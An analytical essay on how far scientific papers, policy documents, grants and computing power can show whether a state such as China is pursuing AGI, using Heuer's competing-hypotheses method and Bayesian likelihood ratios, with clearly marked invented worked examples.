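Most of the other work that 38 North describes is just as narrow. Researchers have used AI to predict droughts, monitor turbines and arrange fuel in a nuclear reactor, and a company has put face and voice recognition into mobile phones. Joshua Pollack, who had examined the abstracts of hundreds of North Korean papers in all fields, gave a similar account in Michigan Public's *Open scientific collaboration may be helping North Korea cheat nuclear sanctions* (2018). He considered some of the research "dual use", meaning it could have both military and civilian applications.

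Sanctions give researchers another reason not to publish. Since 2016 the United Nations has restricted scientific cooperation with North Korea, so a foreign partner might prefer to leave a joint project unpublished. Even so, Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 of the publications that 38 North counted.

In June 2025 an AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said it had "set a high goal" of using GPT technology to replace people's intellectual labour, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. That sounds close to a common definition of AGI, but it is only a statement of ambition, and what North Koreans have published on the subject is more basic. The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* (2025) mentions a special feature in a science magazine that year analysing GPT-4, which was then about two years old.

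The best way to learn more from publications would be to read the domestic journals. Kim's *The Bank of Korea Analyzes North Korean Economic Journals Using AI* describes one such study, in which a South Korean central bank economist analysed the titles of 2,757 papers from a North Korean economics journal. He concluded that the state was planning reform and opening at home while promoting isolation abroad. Titles show what a government allows economists to discuss, not necessarily what it will do. Still, this one journal supplied about 17 times as many papers as 38 North found on AI.

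## How far papers can establish a state's intent

Even a complete set of genuine papers describes only what scientists do, so an analyst has to infer the government's purpose. Scholars of intelligence work face a similar gap between a rival's capabilities (what it can do) and its intentions (what it plans to do).

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compares three theories of how observers judge a rival's intentions. In the first, observers look at actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because states with good and bad intentions can equally take actions that require none. In the second, they look at military capabilities, especially large changes in them. In the third, which is Yarhi-Milo's own, leaders trust vivid impressions, such as those from face-to-face meetings, while intelligence agencies rely on the weapons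 data they specialise in collecting. She reviewed more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union and found that her theory fitted best, but she did not examine whether the observers were right.

A team that has spent a year collecting papers may read intentions into them, but most papers reveal little about what a state intends. A scientist can easily mention AGI in an introduction, and a government that only wanted better factories would also fund AI research. Spending is stronger evidence if it makes sense only for a government that wants AGI.

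### What papers can do for each claim

The table takes the four meanings of "the country is pursuing AGI" in turn and adds what would count against each.

| Claim | What papers can do | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Some scientists work on relevant problems | Prove it, for a reader who accepts the list of precursors | A thorough search finds almost no such papers |
| Some institutions have AGI as their mission | Support it, if the staff's papers match the declared mission | The staff publish almost entirely on narrow applications |
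| The state funds the work because it wants AGI | Support it weakly, unless they lead to a grant whose terms name that goal | Precursor papers have state funding no more often than other AI papers |
| The state runs a concentrated program | Leave it almost untouched, unless they reveal coordination | Laboratories duplicate one another's work for years |

CSET's 2023 corpus is unsuitable for the funding comparison, because the points system that guided its second round of searching favoured state-funded papers.

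### The argument of the 2023 study

The study's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Chinese government and leading Chinese scientists say China is working toward general AI.
2. If they mean it, Chinese scientists will be publishing research on its precursors.
3. Chinese scientists are publishing such research.
4. Therefore the claim is genuine.

CSET does not state the second premise. Even with that premise, the conclusion follows only if such papers would be much rarer when the claim was empty, which depends on who makes the claim.

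Papers are fairly good evidence that an individual scientist is sincerely working toward AGI. Years of work on continual learning leave less time for other research, so someone who used AGI only as a slogan would probably publish on something else. Papers are much weaker evidence that the state is directing the work, because a country with a large research community would produce similar papers anyway. Many precursors to AGI are also useful in ordinary products. A company with no interest in AGI would still pay for a factory robot that can learn a new job without forgetting its old one.

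The team also already believed that the state was directing the research. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, had described a "state-backed plan" to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human cognition. They may have been right, but the 2023 papers were not an independent discovery of that plan.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) warns that people tend to see central planning behind whatever another government does. Bargaining between departments, blunders and officials acting on their own may explain the same events. He also says that people tend to explain others' behaviour by character and their own by circumstances. An American analyst might assume that a Chinese paper on machine reasoning was written to serve a national goal, but that a similar American paper was written to earn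 a professorship.

Assuming central direction is more reasonable for China than for many countries, because China publishes national technology plans and funds them. In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer accepts assumptions about how things are usually done in a country, provided the analyst states them and checks how much the conclusion depends on them. CSET's conclusion about the state depends heavily on the assumption of central direction.

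Ignoring official statements would also be a mistake, although some are false. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, its new government had won election partly on a promise to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. According to Heuer, most American analysts apparently dismissed this as campaign rhetoric, and the tests surprised them. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but photographs later confirmed missiles there that could reach targets deep inside the United States, as Zlotnick recalls in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*.

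### Comparing rival explanations

Heuer thought analysts too often pick a likely answer and then look for evidence that fits it. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommends listing all the reasonable explanations and comparing each item of evidence with each explanation. Evidence that fits them all doesn't help an analyst choose between them, just as a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

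The table applies his method to some hypothetical evidence.

| Evidence | Scientists follow their own interests | The state wants better products | The state wants AGI and funds separate efforts | The state runs a concentrated program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of precursor papers | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Leading scientists say they want AGI | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A large grant program requires progress toward AGI | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
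| Laboratories build parts of one general system to a common schedule | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| Laboratories duplicate one another's work for years | Fits | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

The first two rows don't help to choose between the explanations, and most of what CSET found in 2023 belongs in them. Heuer would remove such rows and then favour the explanation that conflicts with the fewest pieces of evidence. He prefers this to counting the evidence that fits each explanation, because an analyst can easily find plenty of evidence to fit almost any reasonable theory.

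Counting conflicts is crude, since a fact that conflicts slightly with an explanation counts as much as one that nearly rules it out. Heuer calls the result a rough ranking and suggests that an analyst could instead estimate how probable each item of evidence would be under each explanation.

### The likelihood ratio

Those estimates give a **likelihood ratio**, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Zlotnick, who took part in CIA research on the method, gives the rule for using it:

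revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an analyst begins with a 30 percent belief that a country has a state program to build AGI. Her prior odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She thinks a search would have a 95 percent chance of finding a large body of precursor papers if there were a program, and an 85 percent chance if there weren't. The search finds them, so the calculation is:

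likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12

revised odds = 0.43 × 1.12 ≈ 0.48

revised belief = 0.48 ÷ (1 + 0.48) ≈ 32 percent

Her belief has risen by only two percentage points. If the evidence had been five times as likely with a program as without one, it would have raised the odds to about 2.14 to 1 and her belief to about 68 percent.

Finding few such papers would have changed her estimate more. That result had a 5 percent chance with a program and a 15 percent chance without one, so it would have lowered her estimate that a program existed from 30 percent to 12.5 percent. On these numbers, the search was a reasonable way to cast doubt on a program but a poor way to confirm one.

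The 85 percent figure matters most, and reading more of the country's papers won't help estimate it. That requires searching the papers of countries without a program, which CSET did not do. If only half of those countries had a similar body of papers, the ratio would be 1.9 and her belief would rise to 45 percent.

CIA analysts used the same method in the 1970s to estimate the risk of war in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example in which an analyst sees a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it is not, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent. Papers that mention AGI may likewise be nearly as common when a state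 is not pursuing it.

"No program" can also cover very different situations. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that moves troops toward a small neighbour's border. The move is weaker evidence of a coming invasion once the analyst considers that the large country may only be trying to frighten its neighbour. A country with no AGI program might likewise neglect AI altogether or spend heavily on it for economic reasons. Once the analyst has used budgets to rule out neglect, precursor papers are almost as likely without a program as with one, so the likelihood ratio falls close to 1.

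### Why 850 papers are not 850 pieces of evidence

Applying the ratio of 1.12 again for every paper would be a serious mistake. Thirty papers would then raise the analyst's belief in a program from 30 percent to 92 percent, and 850 would produce odds of more than 10^40 to 1 in favour of one.

The percentages in the example were the chances of finding a large body of papers, not of finding each one. The papers also have common causes, because one large research community produced them, one team chose them, and the team found some by searching for other work by researchers whose papers it already had. An analyst who already has 800 such papers should expect to find another whether or not the state has a program.

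Heuer notes that many related reports may be no more informative than one. Schweitzer and his colleagues dealt with this by asking any analyst who thought two items overlapped to rate only one of them. Here, that means treating the whole corpus as a single item. More papers from the same search make it more certain that the research exists, but they add almost no evidence about whether the state is directing it.

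### Features that would be better evidence

Some features of papers would be much less common without a state program, although each has possible innocent explanations.

A paper's acknowledgements may lead the analyst to a call for grant proposals that names general AI as the goal. The call is better evidence of intent than the funder's name alone because it puts the funder's purpose in writing. But officials may have used a fashionable phrase, or one department may have acted without support from higher levels of government. In China, 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence, could also mean general-purpose software. The analyst should check how much money was involved, whether it went to precursor research, and whether renewal of the grant depended on progress toward generality.

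An analyst judging a state's intent should allow for her doubts about the wording of a call. Suppose she is 75 percent sure that the call refers to AGI and, if it does, 75 percent sure that the state wants AGI. Multiplying the two, as Heuer does in a similar example, gives 56 percent. The probability that the state wants AGI would be somewhat higher, because it might want AGI even if the call meant something else.

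Similar targets at several institutions are not enough to show coordination, because researchers around the world already compete on the same public tests. A division of labour would be stronger evidence, for example if one laboratory built a memory system to a specification that another had published for its planning software. Even then, the laboratories might be working for the same company rather than for the state.

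Defence researchers may co-author papers on general methods such as continual learning, which suggests a wider military interest than papers on missile guidance would. This could also have an innocent explanation, because military universities employ ordinary computer scientists, some of whom hold two jobs. According to CSET, Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in the 2023 corpus, has senior posts at both the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the National University of Defense Technology. Counting every paper of his as a military link would greatly exaggerate the connection. It helps to check whether defence co-authors are more common on precursor papers than on AI papers in general.

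A sudden change at many laboratories, such as a switch to the same narrow topic within a few months, could mean that somebody gave an order, but it could also follow a foreign breakthrough such as ChatGPT or happen by chance. Heuer reports that German bombs hit London in a close to random pattern during the Second World War, yet Londoners thought they saw patterns in the hits, and some used them to decide where to live. An analyst who watches dozens of laboratories should therefore decide in advance how large a change would count as evidence, and check whether laboratories in other countries changed direction at the same time.

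Two such features may be weaker evidence together than they seem. Suppose a grant call is three times as likely with a program as without one, and shared milestones are four times as likely. If the two are independent, they raise an analyst's belief that a program exists from 30 percent to 84 percent. But if the grant required its recipients to agree on milestones, an analyst who knows about the grant would already expect to find them. The milestones might then be only 1.5 times as likely with a program as without one, which would raise her belief to 66 percent instead.

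An analyst who finds none of these features should only slightly lower her estimate of the chance that the state is pursuing artificial general intelligence, because a state that wanted to hide such a program would try to keep these features out of published papers.

### Wording a judgment

A judgment should include both a probability and a level of confidence. Probability is how likely the claim is to be true, and confidence reflects how good the evidence is. Someone who has tested a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, but an analyst who says 50 percent because she knows almost nothing should have low confidence.

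Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that a single judgment of this kind often cannot be called right or wrong. If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky. Many judgments together can be tested by checking whether generals win about 70 percent of the battles in which they claim that chance. An analyst can allow for such a test by giving probabilities and dates, and by adding smaller, checkable predictions, such as whether a second ministry will issue a similar grant call within a year.

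Dates are also necessary because governments change their minds. Zlotnick observes that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time, so papers from 2018 to 2022 are better evidence of China's aims in those years than of its aims now.

The main limits belong next to the judgment, since readers may repeat only the headline.

The model judgments below are about an invented country. Its scientists published 600 precursor papers from 2023 to 2025, and 40 of them acknowledge a grant program whose call for proposals names AGI as a goal. The analyst found no sign of shared milestones.

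We have high confidence that scientists in Country A almost certainly (more than 95 percent) worked on several likely precursors of AGI between 2023 and 2025. Two experts read the papers separately and agreed on most of them. The papers do not show that this work was unusual for a country of A's size or that the government directed it.

We judge with medium confidence that Country A's science ministry probably funded some of this research because it wanted AGI (about 70 percent). The ministry listed AGI as a goal in its call for proposals, and most of the money went to precursor research. It may instead have used a popular term to promote commercial software. A second call with specific tests of generality would raise this estimate.

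> Country A probably does not have a concentrated state program to build AGI, but there is about a 30 percent chance that it does. This low-confidence estimate rests mainly on the country's history of large technology projects, because the papers would look much the same with or without a program. Information about budgets, computing power or staff movements could raise or lower it substantially.

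## Checking the papers against policy, money and computing power: the dispute over China

Papers reveal little about why a state funds research, so people who argue over China's aims rely mainly on official documents, money, institutes and computing power. Several have reached opposite conclusions from the same documents, partly because they translate one Chinese term differently.

### The wording of the 2017 plan

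CSET reads China's 2017 AI plan as announcing an intent to create broadly capable AI. The Chinese text, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), contains the term 通用人工智能 only once. It does not appear among the goals for 2020, 2025 or 2030. It comes in a box listing eight fields of basic theory, as the last of five topics under "big data intelligence":

> 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论
>
> (data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI)

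Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council used 通用 to mean only "general-purpose" or "common", as in high-end general-purpose chips and common standards for military and civilian AI. This favours the modest translation, "general-purpose AI". A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cites an article that takes this view and argues that the 2017 plan "did not include a goal of building AGI".

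DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017), published within two weeks of the plan, uses an even weaker phrase, "common AI". But it also translates "mathematical models" as "data models", so the wording may reflect haste more than a considered view of the term.

Hannas and Chang dismissed the whole dispute in an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. They said the researcher Pei Wang had proposed 通用人工智能 for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as "AGI". They had found the two terms used interchangeably in thousands of Chinese documents, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what AI researchers mean by the term, but the officials who drafted the plan may have used it more loosely.

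It is also a stronger claim than Hannas and colleagues made in 2022, when they allowed that the term could cover AI less capable than people.

Parts of the plan that don't use the term support CSET's reading better. The State Council asked for AI with a strong ability to generalise, brain-inspired systems capable of common-sense reasoning, and human-machine systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human intelligence. The plan's research topics include causal models, associative memory and learning from few examples, all of which are close to CSET's precursors.

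These requests show that the state wanted precursor research, but not that it wanted AGI. The State Council's stated reasons for the plan were economic growth, better public services, social stability and national security. Hannas and colleagues saw a further motive in the plan's call for a "first-mover advantage", which they thought implied an ever-widening lead because AI might build better versions of itself. But the plan connects the phrase with international competition and doesn't mention self-improving AI.

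Papers can't show what the officials meant, because scientists who followed the plan's list of topics would have published much the same work on causal reasoning and few-example learning whichever translation is correct.

### Official statements since 2023

Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Communist Party leaders, was the first whose published account promoted 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). Heide saw a clear change of policy, since the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it had rarely mentioned general systems. That is hard to reconcile with CSET's view that general AI had been the aim since 2017.

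State newspapers then explained the term. The Economic Daily defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, contrasted it with AI that can do only specific tasks. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, takes this contrast as evidence that officials meant something more ordinary than AGI. However, the passage he quotes also calls the technology "strong AI" and says it can "generalize and make inferences in a human-like way", which is close to a common definition of AGI.

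ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that the same article said the technology was still in its early stages. So officials may well have had humanlike AI in mind without expecting it soon.

Official interest in the term did not grow steadily after that. Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the meeting that the published account mentioned neither general-purpose AI nor AGI. The account's headline, as translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), included a call for AI to be "Strongly Oriented Toward Applications".

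In August 2025, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, known in English as the AI+ plan, set targets for the use of AI across the economy. Adoption of AI agents and the latest smart devices was to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* considers these targets more symbolic than rigorous, because nobody has an objective way to measure them. They still indicate what officials want to use AI for.

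The term returned in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026:

> 探索通用人工智能发展路径
>
> (explore development paths for general AI)

The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) to advance alongside models for particular industries, so Qian thinks the planners meant something more than large models by 通用人工智能. This inference is reasonable, but they need not have meant human-level intelligence. They may have wanted other routes to versatile AI, such as robots and groups of cooperating agents, both of which they mention just before the phrase.

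Even if Qian is right about what the phrase means, the commitment is small. The planners promised only to "explore" paths, gave the subject less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and left it out of the executive summary. A commenter on LessWrong replies that a five-year plan matters more than the 2017 plan did, because Beijing usually judges provincial leaders by the five-year plan's priorities. If so, more specific documents should follow, and an analyst can check whether they attach funding or tests of generality to the phrase.

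### Four readings of China's aims

Hannas and Chang believe the state is backing several routes to general AI at once, so anyone who looks only at large language models will underestimate the effort.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, goes further and describes AGI as a top-priority state project. It traces the term through local measures: an institute that Beijing founded in 2020, a city plan it issued in 2023, a three-year plan adopted by Anhui province, and a program Shanghai announced in 2025 that divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. It also argues that wide use of AI pays for advanced research and wins political support for it, so a focus on applications doesn't show that officials are indifferent to AGI.

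That last argument is persuasive, but much of the Jamestown Foundation's other evidence depends on reading "general" as "AGI" wherever it occurs. For example, it says that AGI entered national industrial strategy in June 2025, when a ministry discussed how to develop general and industry-specific large models. The ministry's term for general large models was 通用大模型, which Qian distinguishes from AGI. The Jamestown Foundation also treats the AI+ plan as a milestone for AGI, although Chan notes that the plan does not refer directly to AGI.

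Others think China's priority is to put AI to use. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they have fewer chips and less money than American companies. Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026).

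Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested in AGI but don't share Silicon Valley's conviction about it. She attributes the ambition to scientists and companies, who present their work in terms of the government's targets for adopting AI. She also suggests that a shortage of chips gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories of AGI in which robots and real-world data matter more than computing power.

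Qian cites phrases in the 2026 plan that these scientists had already used as evidence that they are influencing policy. One example is "swarm intelligence" (群体智能), which a Tsinghua scientist discussed in a 2025 speech on AGI. But the State Council had made swarm intelligence one of its eight fields of theory in 2017, when the term mainly meant large groups of people cooperating over the internet, so the scientist may have borrowed it from the government. A better example from Qian is Zheng Nanning, a professor with his own theory of AGI, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, although the official account of that session did not mention AGI.

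| Reading | Main evidence | Use of scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed pursuit by several routes (Hannas and Chang) | Official plans, statements by scientists and institutes, papers | Heavy |
| AGI at the centre of strategy (Jamestown Foundation) | Party speeches, national and local plans, institutes, company statements | None |
| Deployment first (Chan, Brookings, The Wire China) | Official plans, chip policy, spending, products | Very little |
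| Curiosity at the top, ambition from below (Qian) | Speeches, interviews, the 2026 plan, company projects | A few, as examples |

The four readings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. ChinaTalk asked whether China was racing to build AGI, and its test required a belief that machines would surpass people in nearly every field within years rather than decades. It staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic and sided with the sceptic. A government could fail that test and still fund AGI research as a long-term bet, which is closer to what Hannas and Chang claim. The Jamestown Foundation and Chan, however, directly contradict each other on how important AGI is to the Chinese government.

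### Institutes and grants

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the best evidence that the Chinese state has paid for AGI research because it wanted AGI. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the city government supported the institute's creation in 2020 and that the national science and education ministries also backed it. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which makes "general-purpose software" a much less plausible translation. The institute has also hosted a national key laboratory since 2022, a further sign of central support.

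The institute's 39 papers in CSET's 2023 corpus suggest that its staff were publishing on the subjects it was founded to study. But an analyst can't tell from one institute how much priority the state gives to that institute's goal. To judge that, the analyst would need to compare its budget and staff numbers over several years with those of institutes working on ordinary applications.

Its director, Zhu Songchun, evidently wanted more. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* describes his proposal to a national advisory body that China raise AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Cold War program that produced the country's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He presumably thought China didn't yet have a national program for AGI. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes a report that some delegates to China's annual political meetings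 cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023. A year later, most saw AGI as a distant goal.

China's 2017 plan included a major national AI project meant to concentrate resources on breakthroughs. According to ChinaTalk, the project ended up spending only about $300 million, on grants for dozens of small studies. That would fit the scattered papers that CSET found.

The industry ministry later named 通用人工智能 as a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described called for data centres with only 1,024 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. A centre with 1,024 processors would be enough for useful experiments but not for training a leading language model.

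Local events are even weaker evidence. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2023 competition in Anhui for applications of 通用人工智能, which attracted more than 300 teams. Because the contest was for applications, it probably concerned versatile software that already existed.

Larger sums tend to have broader purposes. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The money covers chips, data, robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft, so analysts can assign almost none of it to AGI with confidence.

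### Computing power

Computing power is a good check on claims about large language models, because a leading model needs many chips in one place. Brookings reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. Tom's Hardware (2026) later put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion, an average of $181 billion each. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend about $52 billion over three years, then the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. That is about $17.5 billion a year, or about a tenth of the average for the four American companies, although Alibaba may have raised its plans since.

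Low spending may mean only that China lacks chips. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if American export controls allowed it. The sceptic replies that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000 each, but spread them among many small centres that often stood partly idle. If that estimate is right, the way China distributed its chips is better evidence against a concentrated program than the number it had.

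There were shortages too. In 2023 the city of Beijing called its need for computing power "urgent" and planned to borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Both accounts could be true if the idle chips were in the wrong places or unsuitable for training large models.

Chan proposes that if Beijing had begun to race, it would rush to import American chips, take control of the computing power that companies own, and stop promoting open models. He found none of these signs in February 2026.

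The first is the most informative, because refusing chips means giving up computing power. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have accepted the chips. One that expected it in 15 years might refuse them to become independent of American suppliers. The decision is therefore evidence against a race, but not against a long-term program.

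The second sign could be easy to misread. In DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a state-backed network to pool computing power across the country. She explains it as a way to get more out of scarce hardware, though it might look like central control. An analyst would want to know who uses the network. Thousands of ordinary customers would suggest economic policy, while a few large training runs with priority over everyone else would suggest something closer to an AGI program.

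There are hints that China's approach to open models is changing. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society in 2026 that the government had not pressed them to close their models, but public reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would be consistent with a race to AGI, but also with a wish to protect valuable products or keep dangerous tools from other countries.

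All three signs rest on the assumption that AGI will come from large models. They would be of little use for detecting the kind of effort Hannas and Chang describe, because research on brain-inspired AI may need far fewer chips. For embodied AI, an analyst could look at the robot training centres that local governments have funded, where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. It would be a sign of work toward AGI if the data from many centres went into one general model, but would look like industrial policy if each centre trained machines for local factories.

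### What company leaders say

Several Chinese founders have said they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called it "our destination" in 2024, using the English abbreviation, which avoids the translation problem. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that AI would then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Others are doubtful, including Robin Li of Baidu, who has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it.

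Company statements about AGI also help to sell shares. Qian notes that Zhang Peng of Zhipu (also called Z.ai) described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. An analyst can check such a statement against the company's technical reports and spending, and should give it more weight if the company keeps funding research with no obvious product.

Company statements are much weaker evidence about the state. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, but in the report he is said to have discussed with Li, the government promised wider use of large models, not a push for AGI. Chan adds that if Beijing wanted to hide an AGI program, it would probably discourage company leaders from using the term in public. Their public use of it therefore makes a secret national effort involving these companies somewhat less likely, but is little evidence about military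 laboratories.

### Military writing

In its 2017 plan, the State Council included a section on sharing AI between the military and civilians. It wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment, and called for regular contact between universities, companies and the defence industry. It also said that research on basic theory should serve both sides. Taken literally, that requirement covers the plan's line on 通用人工智能 (general AI), but the section gives no military purpose for general AI in particular.

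Articles by military researchers need more caution than official plans. Suppose two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's main research institution, publish an article urging the country to study "strong AI". The article shows that they favour the idea and that an editor thought it worth publishing. It doesn't show that their commanders agree. The military may not have adopted the idea, since the researchers are still arguing for it.

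The article would become better evidence if its language later appeared in official doctrine, a procurement notice or a budget. An analyst should also look for military writers who take the opposite view. Armed forces publish a lot of speculation about future war, and an analyst who collects only the articles on strong AI may see a consensus that doesn't exist.

### The same tests applied to the United States

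By most of these tests, the United States looks more committed to AGI than China does. OpenAI and Anthropic openly pursue it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as a target for AI that can build its own successor. American companies also have far more computing power and keep most of their best models closed.

American officials also talk more openly about a race. Chan says key members of the Biden administration compared AGI to the atomic bomb and feared that China would get it first, which became an important reason for restricting chip exports. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race". But a government can deny chips to a rival, or have a Pentagon committee study its progress, without running a program to build AGI.

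Most of the American evidence concerns companies, and their spending does not amount to a state AGI program. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models closed, so closed models don't reveal the government's aims. In fact, according to Brookings, the US government's AI Action Plan supports open models.

An analyst who counts Alibaba's data centres as part of a Chinese state effort should count Microsoft's as part of an American one, or explain the difference. The Chinese Communist Party's greater power over companies could justify treating the two differently, but the analyst would need evidence that officials had used that power for such an effort, such as an order to train a particular model or to hand over chips for a national project.
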